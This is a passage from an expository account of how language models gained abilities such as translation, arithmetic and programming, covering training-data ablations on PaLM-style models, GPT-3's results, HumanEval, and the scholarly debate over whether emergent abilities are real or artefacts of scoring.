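With five examples in the prompt, PaLM averaged 50.3 with either label, because the examples also showed which language to write in. Its zero-shot scores with the usual prompt therefore understated how well it could translate. Manyika's remark about "very few amounts of prompting" fits these results quite well if he meant that a few examples were enough to bring out an ability PaLM already had.

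### Training models without the translations

PaLM's training text contained millions of translations, but PaLM might have learned to translate even without them. Briakou and colleagues tested this by training smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on different selections of that text. They trained every model on the same amount of text, about 105 billion tokens, so comparing the two sizes isolates the effect of the number of parameters.

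The researchers left out computer code and sorted the rest of the training text into English (84.4%), other languages (14.1%), bilingual text without detected translations (1.0%) and text with translations (0.5%). They trained one model of each size on the full mixture. For the other models, they removed one group after another, starting with the translations, and replaced the removed text with more from the remaining groups.

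The table gives the average zero-shot BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, the four languages with the most text.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Translations removed | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| All bilingual text removed | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| All non-English text removed | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing the translations, which made up half a percent of the training text, lowered the smaller model's score by 59% and the larger model's by less than 8%. Even with five examples in the prompt, removing the translations lowered the smaller model's score from 14.8 to 8.9 and the larger model's from 30.4 to 27.4.

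The larger model depended more on translations in languages with less text. For a group of eleven languages that includes Russian, Chinese and Arabic, its zero-shot score fell by more than a fifth without them, from 13.0 to 10.2. For the 29 languages with the least text, including Bengali, the model averaged only 2.6 even with the full mixture, so its score could not fall much.

The most surprising number in the table, including to Briakou and colleagues, is the 17.3 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on nominally English text. They observe that the model's ability to translate was limited to languages written in the Latin script, and suggest that it used both foreign text that their filters had missed and similarities between languages.

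The Latin script can't fully explain the scores, because the model scored 7.4 from Russian, which uses Cyrillic, and only 1.5 from Vietnamese, which uses Latin letters. It scored far higher from French (23.1) and Portuguese (24.6), which both share much of their vocabulary with English. The Portuguese score was slightly higher than with the full mixture, which suggests that differences of about a point don't mean much.

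Translation from English depended more heavily on text in other languages. With five examples in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.7 chrF from English into the four most common languages after training on the full mixture, but only 25.8 after training on nominally English text. GPT-2 had also translated better into English than into French, for much the same reason.

### The same sentences, together or apart

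A more direct way to test the value of parallel text is to keep the sentences and change only their arrangement. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on mostly English web text, to which they added tens of millions of English sentences with Indonesian or Chinese translations. In one model's training text, each sentence stood next to its translation. In another's, they shuffled the English sentences, so that each Indonesian or Chinese sentence came before a random English one. The zero-shot BLEU scores were:

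| Added sentences | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Shuffled apart | 2.0 | 14.7 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Next to their translations | 22.0 | 27.5 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

Both models with added sentences had seen the same words, but the one that saw the sentences side by side translated much better, especially out of English. The score of 14.7 for Indonesian shows that a model can also learn some translation from sentences it never sees together. Qorib and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so small differences in the table may be noise.

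They also trained models with added translations in only one direction. A model that saw English sentences followed by their Indonesian translations scored 44.2 in that direction and 0.07 in reverse. It had learned only to continue English with Indonesian. Parallel text on the web appears in both orders, which may be why large models can usually translate in both directions.

These experiments involved far more parallel text than gets into training data by accident. But Qorib and colleagues also looked at the model that had no added translations. They compared Indonesian and Chinese words that were about equally common in its training text. The model was more likely to translate a word correctly if it had appeared within 2,048 tokens of its English translation.

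Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested the effect of accidental bilingual text by removing it. They paired English with French, German and Spanish, using 60 billion tokens of web text for each language. They used a language detector to find documents that might contain two languages, then a large language model to check and classify them. About 2% of the documents really were bilingual. Of these, 14% were parallel text, such as doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages, dictionaries and Airbnb listings. Another 72% mixed two languages without translating, and the rest were accidents, such as a French software notice on an English page.

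The researchers then trained twelve models of 1.35 billion parameters, four for each pair of languages. The BLEU scores below are averages over both directions of the three pairs, measured with five examples in the prompt.

| Training text | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| All documents | 22.3 |
| Bilingual documents removed | 9.8 |
| Removed, then parallel documents restored | 20.2 |
| Removed, then mixed-language documents restored | 12.4 |

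(The scores that Shao and colleagues print for the six directions average slightly higher in the last three rows, at 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8, but the pattern is the same.)

Parallel documents made up only about 0.3% of the text, yet restoring them recovered most of the loss. Mixed-language documents were about five times as common but helped far less. This is strong evidence that small models learn translation mainly from translations, and that documents merely containing two languages aren't enough.

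When asked for German, the models trained without bilingual documents produced it only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on everything. Most of their other outputs were in English. Even their German outputs scored only 7.7, compared with 17.4 for the model trained on everything. These translations often had roughly the right meaning but lost details. One dropped the word "immediately", and another turned a man's "kids" into his family.

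To find the cause, Shao and colleagues compared the vectors that the models produced for words and sentences in two languages. At one of the earlier layers, a word's nearest match in the other language was its translation 41% of the time in the normal model, but only 20% of the time in the model trained without bilingual documents. For whole sentences, the figures were 61% and 56%. The model without bilingual documents could still match sentences with the same meaning, but was much worse at matching individual words. This fits their results on reasoning and reading tests in other languages, most of which barely changed.

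### What size adds

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the removal experiments on PaLM's text. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite Briakou and colleagues as evidence that models can still translate after parallel text is carefully removed. Qorib and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that models trained without bilingual text can't translate between English and languages in other scripts. Wu's reading fits the results for the 8-billion-parameter model and for French, while Qorib's better fits the results for the smaller model and for most languages with little text.

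Wu and colleagues conclude that the explanation must lie in a more basic mechanism inside the models. They studied a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 with a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, and found 45 that appear to start the process of translation. Doubling the strength of one of them cut the share of unfaithful English-to-Chinese outputs, such as text in the wrong language, from 19% to 10%. The same change also helped with Japanese, Russian and Arabic, although the researchers had used only Chinese to find the feature.

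This is a good explanation of how a model starts translating when prompted, and it may be related to PaLM's tendency to answer in the wrong language. But it doesn't explain how the model learned that "Kinder" is German for "kids". The features could have come from training on parallel text. Google had also trained this version of Gemma to follow instructions, which makes it weak evidence of what pretraining alone produces.

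The case for size rests mainly on the two models that Briakou and colleagues trained on the same nominally English text. The smaller scored 1.1 and the larger 17.3, and they differed mainly in number of parameters. Size clearly mattered a great deal, but it's less clear how the extra parameters helped.

Larger models may need less parallel text because they are better at connecting languages that they have seen separately. They can start from names, numbers and shared words, then connect some other words that occur in similar contexts. The experiment in which Qorib and colleagues shuffled Indonesian sentences apart shows that even a small model can do this to some extent. A larger model's greater ability to connect languages would also explain why the 8-billion-parameter model lost so little when only the translations were missing.

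The other possibility is that larger models learn more from the few translations that remain. No filter in these studies was perfect, and the one Briakou and colleagues used counted an English passage with a short French phrase as English. If even 0.1% of their "English" text was in other languages, the model would have trained on 105 million tokens of it. This leftover text must explain at least part of the 17.3, because an English speaker who has never seen any French can guess "important" but not "travailler".

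Both could easily be true. One way to separate them would be to filter the text much more strictly and retrain the 8-billion-parameter model. A large drop in its score would mean that it had relied on the leftovers. Blevins and Zettlemoyer doubt that anyone can remove all foreign text from a web dataset of this size, but researchers should be able to remove more of it and see whether the score keeps falling. Shao and colleagues trained no larger models and acknowledge that these might react differently to losing bilingual text.

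Under both accounts, the model learns the foreign words from foreign text, so the ability does not come from scale alone. The model's size affects how much text it needs, and what kind. A developer who trains a larger model on the same data may therefore find that it can learn a language that was too rare for the previous model.

That may be what happened with Bengali, but the evidence is weak. Zero-shot scores for translating Bengali into English were 0.1 at 1 billion parameters, 1.2 at 8 billion and 30.8 for PaLM. PaLM was 68 times the size of the 8-billion-parameter model, but it had also trained on about seven times as much text, and no experiment has separated the effects of the two differences. The trend in the removal experiments suggests that PaLM might have translated French almost as well without any of its 6.6 million French pairs. There is no similar trend to extrapolate for Bengali,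 because removing translation pairs could hardly lower a score of 1.2.

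## GPT-3: arithmetic, translation and code (2020–2021)

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, fifteen months after GPT-2. It could add three-digit numbers, translate French much better than GPT-2, and write short computer programs. OpenAI's paper included tests of arithmetic and translation but not programming. Most people learned that GPT-3 could program from users, who began posting its programs online in July.

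### What OpenAI changed and what it tested

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI kept GPT-2's design, except that some of GPT-3's layers draw only on nearby tokens.

The training text changed much more. OpenAI had avoided Common Crawl for GPT-2, but for GPT-3 it filtered Common Crawl for pages that resembled high-quality text and made them 60% of the training mixture. The rest came from an expanded WebText, two collections of books and English Wikipedia.

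OpenAI also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters. All eight trained on 300 billion tokens, so comparing them shows the effect of size fairly well.

OpenAI's main hypothesis was that larger models would make better use of examples in the prompt. It tested this on more than two dozen existing datasets. It also invented some tasks that the training text was unlikely to contain, such as unscrambling words and adding random numbers. These proved useful because a bug had left parts of some existing test sets in the training text, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

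### Where the jump in addition falls

The arithmetic test had ten kinds of problem, with 2,000 random examples of each. For two-digit addition, OpenAI drew both numbers at random from 0 to 99 and asked questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" Only the exact answer counted. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 50 solved problems in the prompt.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
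|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 100 | 80.4 |

Accuracy on two-digit addition rises slowly up to 6.7 billion parameters, then jumps from 12% to 56% when the size doubles. On three-digit addition, the biggest jump is from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. OpenAI trained no models between those two sizes, so we can't tell whether accuracy rose suddenly at a particular size or steadily across the range. The scoring may also exaggerate the jump, since an answer with one wrong digit gets no credit, and researchers later debated how much this matters.

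The prompt also affects where the jump occurs. With one solved problem instead of 50, the 13-billion-parameter model got 73% of two-digit sums right. Oddly, this was higher than its score with 50, so anyone who had tested it only with 50 would have underestimated it. GPT-3 needed examples for its best results. With none, it scored 77% on two-digit addition and 34% on three-digit addition.

Earlier research had found that loss falls along a smooth curve as the computation used in training grows, and OpenAI extended that curve by another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. GPT-3's loss could therefore have been predicted quite accurately from the results of the smaller models. Those results gave little reason to expect 80% accuracy on three-digit addition, because the only hint was the second-largest model's 8%.

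GPT-3's arithmetic was also uneven in ways a person's would not be. It got 94% of three-digit subtractions right, but only 21% of problems such as 9 × (7 + 5), which involve three single-digit numbers. It got 29% of two-digit multiplications right, about a quarter of four-digit additions and subtractions, and about a tenth of five-digit ones. It had to give each answer immediately. Researchers later got much better results on multi-step problems by prompting models to write out their working.

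### Calculation or memory

OpenAI checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers by searching the training text for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in its test, written either with plus and equals signs or with the word "plus". It found 17 of them (0.8%), and 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems. GPT-3 got about 1,600 of the additions right, so it can't have copied most of those answers from text in these formats.

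The search would have missed sums laid out in other ways, such as the columns of a table. OpenAI also ran it only for three-digit problems. The test allowed a million different three-digit additions but only 10,000 two-digit ones, which a large model could memorise much more easily. The perfect score on two-digit addition is therefore weaker evidence of calculation than the 80% on three-digit addition.

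The 17 matches also show that the training text contained plenty of arithmetic. If the test sums were typical, the number of different three-digit additions in those two formats was about

17 ÷ 2,000 × 1,000,000 = 8,500

GPT-3's training data did not include most of the test sums, but it probably included thousands of similar ones. Although nobody set out to teach the model addition, its ability to add did not come from size alone.

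OpenAI found that GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which would turn 48 + 76 into 114. It took this as a sign that GPT-3 was attempting the calculation. The mistake is decent evidence that the model was not using a memorised table of whole sums, since there is no reason to expect this particular error from such a table. But a model that had memorised only the sums of single digits, and combined them column by column, would make the same mistake.

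A later experiment suggests that both explanations are too simple. *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, from MIT CSAIL, reports that GPT-3 could no longer learn the task from examples when researchers put separators between the digits in the prompt, even though the arithmetic was the same. The paper also notes that GPT-3's tokens don't split numbers into single digits, so the model probably doesn't add digit by digit as children learn to at school. GPT-3 seems to have learned a method that works for most three-digit sums it has never seen, as long as they are in a familiar format.

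### Translation without the English filter

OpenAI had restricted GPT-2 to English pages because it was concerned about the model's limited capacity, but it dropped the language filter for GPT-3. English still made up 93% of the words, but the other 7% came to roughly 20 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, whereas GPT-2's training data had contained perhaps a few million tokens of French.

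The table shows the two models' BLEU scores on the WMT-14 test set and the best earlier results that OpenAI cites. Supervised systems, unlike unsupervised ones, train on large numbers of translated sentences.

| System | English to French | French to English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, several examples | 5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 25.2 | 21.2 |
| GPT-3, one example | 28.3 | 33.7 |
| GPT-3, 64 examples | 32.6 | 39.2 |
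| Best unsupervised system | 37.5 | 34.9 |
| Best supervised system | 45.6 | 35.0 |

GPT-2's scores are best compared with GPT-3's few-shot scores. By Google Cloud's rough guide to such scores, GPT-2's translations into French were almost useless and GPT-3's were understandable. From French into English, GPT-3 beat the best supervised result OpenAI could find, although OpenAI says it didn't know this literature well and suspects that better systems existed.

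A single example translation raised GPT-3's French-to-English score by 12.5 points. One pair of sentences can teach a model hardly any French, so most of the gain must have come from showing it what kind of output to produce. PaLM's zero-shot scores understated its ability in a similar way.

OpenAI reports that translation improved smoothly with size for every language pair and every kind of prompt. This is mostly true of the few-shot scores. For Romanian into English, the smallest model scored only 1, but scores then rose without a dip from 21 at 350 million parameters to 40 at 175 billion. The zero-shot scores for the same task were erratic: 16.3 at 2.7 billion parameters, 8.3 at 6.7 billion and 20.2 at 13 billion. Someone extrapolating from the first two of these would have expected larger models to do worse.

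GPT-3 was weak at translating from English into Romanian. Its few-shot score of 21.0 was more than 10 points below that of earlier unsupervised systems. OpenAI suggests that the cause may be the reuse of GPT-2's vocabulary, which was built for text almost entirely in English.

Translation was the least surprising of these three GPT-3 abilities. GPT-2 could already translate a little, and OpenAI had deliberately allowed more foreign-language text into GPT-3's training data. Comparing the two models therefore can't separate the effect of the extra parameters from that of the extra French text.

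### Users discover the programs

In July 2020, OpenAI began giving selected people access to GPT-3. It wanted outside developers to help explore what the model could do, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* (2020). One early user, the web developer Sharif Shameem, set GPT-3 up to write HTML, the code that defines web pages. He could then type "a button that looks like a watermelon" and get the code for one. Business Insider describes another demonstration, in which he asked for the Google logo, a search box and two light grey buttons, and got a copy of Google's home page. The game programmer John Carmack called GPT-3's ability to "sort of write code" a "recent, almost accidental, discovery".

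Jordan Singer, a product designer at the payments company Square, gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt containing several descriptions of smartphone apps, each followed by matching code for the design tool Figma. GPT-3 could then write similar code for a new description, such as an app for sharing photos. Singer usually had to make a tweak or two before the code worked.

The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020) reports that this ability surprised even GPT-3's designers. The article also quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that GPT-3 "exhibits a capability that no one thought possible". But he was talking about how easily anyone could get useful behaviour from a few examples, which OpenAI had built GPT-3 to test.

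OpenAI's researchers may well have noticed GPT-3's ability to write code before its users did. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) write that their "early investigation" of GPT-3 revealed that it could write simple Python programs from docstrings, which are short descriptions in ordinary English of what a piece of code should do. They don't date this investigation, but they collected the code used to train GPT-3's successor, Codex, in May 2020, two months before Shameem's demonstrations.

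OpenAI had another reason to be interested in code, so the date isn't proof. Deep TabNine, a tool based on GPT-2, had already shown that a language model could complete programs after further training on them. In the blog post *Fun with GPT-3* (2020), a programmer who had been using TabNine for about a year looked forward to a GPT-3 version. Either way, the public didn't learn that GPT-3 could program until at least two months after its training ended.

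OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word. Accounts of this discovery often stress that, including *Language & Coding Creativity*, an essay by OpenAI's Mira Murati, but it leaves out what was in the training text. None of GPT-3's five datasets was a collection of code, but many web pages contain programs. The New York Times' *A.I. Can Now Write Its Own Computer Code* (2021) reports that GPT-3 had apparently learned from these. Tutorials and forum posts often put code next to an explanation in ordinary English, much as news articles in GPT-2's training text put French quotations next to their translations. There seems to be no published count of such passages in GPT-3's training text, although there is one of the translations in PaLM's.

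### How well GPT models could program

Chen and colleagues wrote a test called HumanEval to measure programming ability. It has 164 problems, each with a docstring and a set of automatic checks, about eight on average. A program passes only if it gives the right result on every check. An easy problem asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. They wrote the problems by hand because the web already contained solutions to many existing ones.

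The score depends on how many attempts the model gets. Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 programs for each problem and counted the number c that passed. They then estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. If only 2 of the 200 programs pass, the chance of success is 1% with one attempt but 75% with 100. A tester who allows a single attempt could easily conclude that the model can't solve the problem.

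| Model | Parameters | Code in training | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 billion | No dedicated code dataset | 0% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 8% of the text | 6.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 8% of the text | 11.4% |
| Codex | 300 million | 100 billion tokens of further training | 13.2% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 100 billion tokens of further training | 28.8% |

Chen and colleagues state in their summary that GPT-3 solves 0% of the problems, but their chart gives this result for a model with 12 billion parameters. The chart doesn't show how the full GPT-3, with 175 billion, would have done. The demonstrations suggest that the full model could have solved at least a few of the easy problems.

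The table is strong evidence that training text matters more than size here. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, built outside OpenAI, beat a larger GPT model because their training data contained much more code. With 100 attempts per problem, GPT-Neo solved 21.3%, while GPT models of similar size solved almost none. A Codex model with 300 million parameters did better than all of them.

Of the two Codex models, which had the same training, the larger still performed better. But the researchers were surprised to find that starting from a GPT model made Codex learn faster without improving its final performance over training from scratch. They suggest this was because the code dataset was so large.

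Current models easily solve three-digit sums and HumanEval problems, and people now give them programming jobs that would take a professional many hours.

### Tests chosen in advance

A developer can only measure the abilities it thinks to test. OpenAI tested GPT-3 on translation because GPT-2 had translated a little. It had also worried in 2019 about fake news, so it tested whether people could tell GPT-3's short news articles from real ones. They were right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. But the appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives scores for every task in the paper, and none of the tasks is programming. The results published in May 2020 therefore did not show that GPT-3 could write a web page.

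Even a programming test might not have given early warning. If OpenAI had first run something like HumanEval on its smaller models, the results suggest it would have seen scores near zero at every size up to 12 billion parameters.

It would also have needed a suitable score. Chen and colleagues found that BLEU scores were often similar for programs that worked and programs that didn't. An ability can also be missed because of the prompt. On one of the word puzzles, which required removing stray punctuation from inside a word, GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with no examples in the prompt and 67% of the time with 100.

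Giving outsiders access helped because they tried things that weren't on OpenAI's list. But people mostly post their successes, so a demonstration shows that a model can do something at least once and gives little evidence of how often it fails. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained in July 2020 that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much" and that the model still made very silly mistakes. A year later, HumanEval measured the coding ability that users had found, and by then OpenAI had trained a model specifically to write code.

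## BIG-bench and the dispute over sudden abilities (2022–2026)

GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit sums right, while the next-largest model in its family got 8%. One task can't show how common such jumps are, or whether they reflect a change in the model or the way answers are scored. By 2022, researchers had a much larger collection of scores to argue over.

### A benchmark of 204 tasks

BIG-bench, short for the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, is a collection of tests for language models. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers compiled 204 tasks for it. The tasks included doing arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Researchers ran them on several families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, each in a range of sizes.

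On most tasks, scores rose smoothly as the models got larger. On some, scores stayed near zero across several model sizes and then rose sharply. BIG-bench's researchers called this "breakthrough" behaviour, and other people compared it to water freezing.

### What "emergent" means

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. Most of the later dispute is about this definition. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays close to guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating smaller models' scores.

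That conclusion applies only to extrapolating the score itself. Another measurement might improve steadily while the score stays at zero, and researchers could extrapolate from that instead.

Two of their examples show the shape of the curves. They measure scale mainly by training computation, in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). The first example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects such as history, law and mathematics. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. In three model families, models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less (roughly 10 billion parameters) did no better than guessing on average, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs did much better.

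The second is Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla failed to beat guessing even at their largest sizes, with about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs. Because GPT-3 had not improved with size, OpenAI's researchers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM with five times as much computation. PaLM beat guessing even though it reads in one direction, as GPT-3 does, so the change OpenAI's researchers had suggested was not necessary.

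Wei and colleagues allowed that factors besides size could affect when an ability appears. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat guessing, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, even though PaLM was trained with less computation than either. The researchers suggested that this might be due to PaLM's training text, which contained more code and more languages, and to design changes such as splitting numbers into digits. Nobody had tested these explanations separately, because training so many large models would have cost too much.

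"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also listed dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance, many of them involving abstract reasoning, such as chess. The paper described these tasks as good candidates for abilities that might emerge unexpectedly in later models.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

A few months earlier, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) had described it as paradoxical that a developer can forecast a large model's loss quite precisely but not which particular abilities the model will have. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the temperature on a given day.

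The two facts are compatible because a single skill barely affects the average loss, as the "perfume" example showed. Thousands of skills can improve at different times, some of them abruptly, and still add up to a smooth curve.

Besides GPT-3's addition, Ganguli and colleagues give two examples of abrupt improvement. DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% on MMLU at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. The success rate of a family of Google's program-writing models rose from 6% to 13% when parameters doubled from 68 to 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

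Both examples are less dramatic than the addition scores. Gopher's rise of 30 points came over a nearly fifty-fold increase in size, so its score could have improved steadily in between. The programming score doubled when the size doubled, and looks abrupt mainly because the earlier gains were small.

Ganguli and colleagues worried mainly about safety. If a harmful ability can be absent from every small model and present in a large one, testing the small models gives false reassurance. Separately, they describe how people may not know about an ability until someone types the right input. The game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 further trained on fantasy role-playing, but players found they could steer it onto any subject and so use GPT-3's full range of abilities. An ability found late this way may have been improving steadily before anyone noticed it.

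### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose that an answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If the test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, the model's expected score is

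accuracy = p^L

Token edit distance gives partial credit by counting the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the answer. Its expected value is about L × (1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises. The table compares the two scores for an answer of five tokens.

| Chance that each token is right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
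| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% |

If an answer is five tokens long and errors are independent, a model that gets each token right 20% of the time would score about 0.03% on exact match. Raising per-token accuracy to 50% would lift the score to only about 3%, while an equal gain, from 50% to 80%, would lift it to about 33%.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling laws. If loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, then

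loss = (N/c)^α, with α below zero

p = e^(−loss)

accuracy = e^(−L × loss)

Suppose the loss is 1.6 for the smallest model and halves with every tenfold increase in size. Five-token accuracy at successive sizes is then 0.03%, 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. One formula describes all five sizes, so there was no sudden change in the model. But a tester would need about 3,000 questions to expect one correct answer from the smallest model, and with 200 questions would probably record zero. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore name small test sets as a second cause of apparent jumps, and testing too few large models as a third.

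They admit that tokens aren't independent. A model that forgets to carry a 1, for example, may get two digits wrong. They offer the formula as an approximation that produces curves like the published ones.

Multiple-choice questions need a different argument because the answer is a single letter, and the score depends only on which option gets the highest probability. A model that gives the right option 24% and a wrong one 26% gets no credit, but moving two points from the wrong option to the right one earns it full credit. This can create a jump on one question. On a test with thousands of questions, the jumps should mostly average out unless many answers change from wrong to right at about the same model size, so I find this half of the argument less convincing than the half about long answers.

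### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested their explanation on GPT-3 and its relatives, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

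This is good evidence that scoring exaggerated the jump in arithmetic, but it is only a coarse test of whether the improvement was smooth. OpenAI offered only four model sizes at the time, and the largest was 26 times bigger than the next largest, so any sudden change between those two sizes would have been invisible.

OpenAI's published scores for three-digit addition allow a rough check, because they include a model inside the gap. If a model gets each of the three digits right independently, its implied chance of getting one right is the cube root of its accuracy. That chance rises from 11% to 21% between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, then to 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. Undoing the effect of the scoring makes the curve much less abrupt, but doubling the size from 6.7 to 13 billion still added more than the previous fifty-fold increase. OpenAI trained only one model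 of each size, so part of that could be luck.

For BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues had to work mostly from published scores. They searched for possible jumps with a measure that BIG-bench's researchers had devised:

emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

The steps are the changes in score from each model to the next larger one, and the result is positive if the best score came from a larger model than the worst. If five models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, from smallest to largest, the range is 40 and the median step size is 10, so the result is 40 ÷ 10 = 4. If they score 1, 2, 1, 2 and 40, the range is 39 and the median step size is 1, so the result is 39 ÷ 1 = 39.

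Signs of emergence appeared under at most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred scoring methods. In a separate list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two methods, exact match and multiple choice. The strength of this evidence depends on how many tasks used those two methods, since widely used methods would account for most emergent abilities anyway.

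They also warn that with enough tasks, scoring methods and model families, some curves will look like jumps by chance. They put the number of combinations at around a million. The figures they give (220 tasks, 40 methods and 10 families) multiply to only 88,000, but that is still enough for chance jumps to appear.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used LaMDA's public outputs to rescore multiple-choice tasks on which the model had seemed to jump. When it switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

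Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network classified every character in a group correctly.

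The image experiments prove that scoring alone can produce a convincing jump, but they don't show how many of the jumps in language models arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages. Schaeffer was less careful in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, where he said that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

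Before the paper appeared, BIG-bench's researchers had already noticed that loss on a task could improve smoothly while accuracy jumped. Wei and colleagues confirmed this on six tasks in 2022 but considered it an incomplete explanation, partly because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

### Abilities that wait for a lower loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found tasks on which a continuous score did not improve from the start. It should have if scoring fully explained sudden abilities.

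"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" (2024) compared more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, trained on different amounts of the same English and Chinese text. It plotted their scores on 12 tests against training loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small and trained on a lot of text or larger and trained on less.

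On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, no model did better than random guessing until its loss dropped to about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems.

For the two exams, Du and colleagues also tried continuous scores. The probability that models gave to the right option stayed flat until the loss reached 2.2. The Brier score did improve earlier, but they show that this can happen without the model knowing any more answers. On a question with four options, a model that gives each one 25% gets a Brier score of

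(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A lower Brier score is better. A model that puts all its confidence in one of four options at random scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.5. It can halve that to 0.75 by spreading its confidence evenly across the options. Before the threshold, Du's models did no better than 0.75. The effect of hedging also makes the LaMDA result harder to interpret, because a smooth improvement in the Brier score may partly reflect better hedging.

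Another possible explanation is that the models had already picked up some of the knowledge and were learning how multiple-choice questions work. That would make the threshold much less interesting. But one of the eight tests with steady progress, a reading test called RACE, used multiple-choice prompts much like MMLU's. Du and colleagues think the two tests showed different patterns because MMLU is harder, since RACE supplies an article containing the information and MMLU doesn't.

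The curve bends at the threshold rather than jumping, which is consistent with the claim that models improve gradually. But a continuous score doesn't always give early warning, since anyone extrapolating from models with a loss above 2.2 would have predicted that performance would stay at chance.

Their result also explains why an ability can seem to depend on size. With a fixed amount of text, loss follows

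loss(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. If the ability appears below a loss of η, the smallest model that has it has

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

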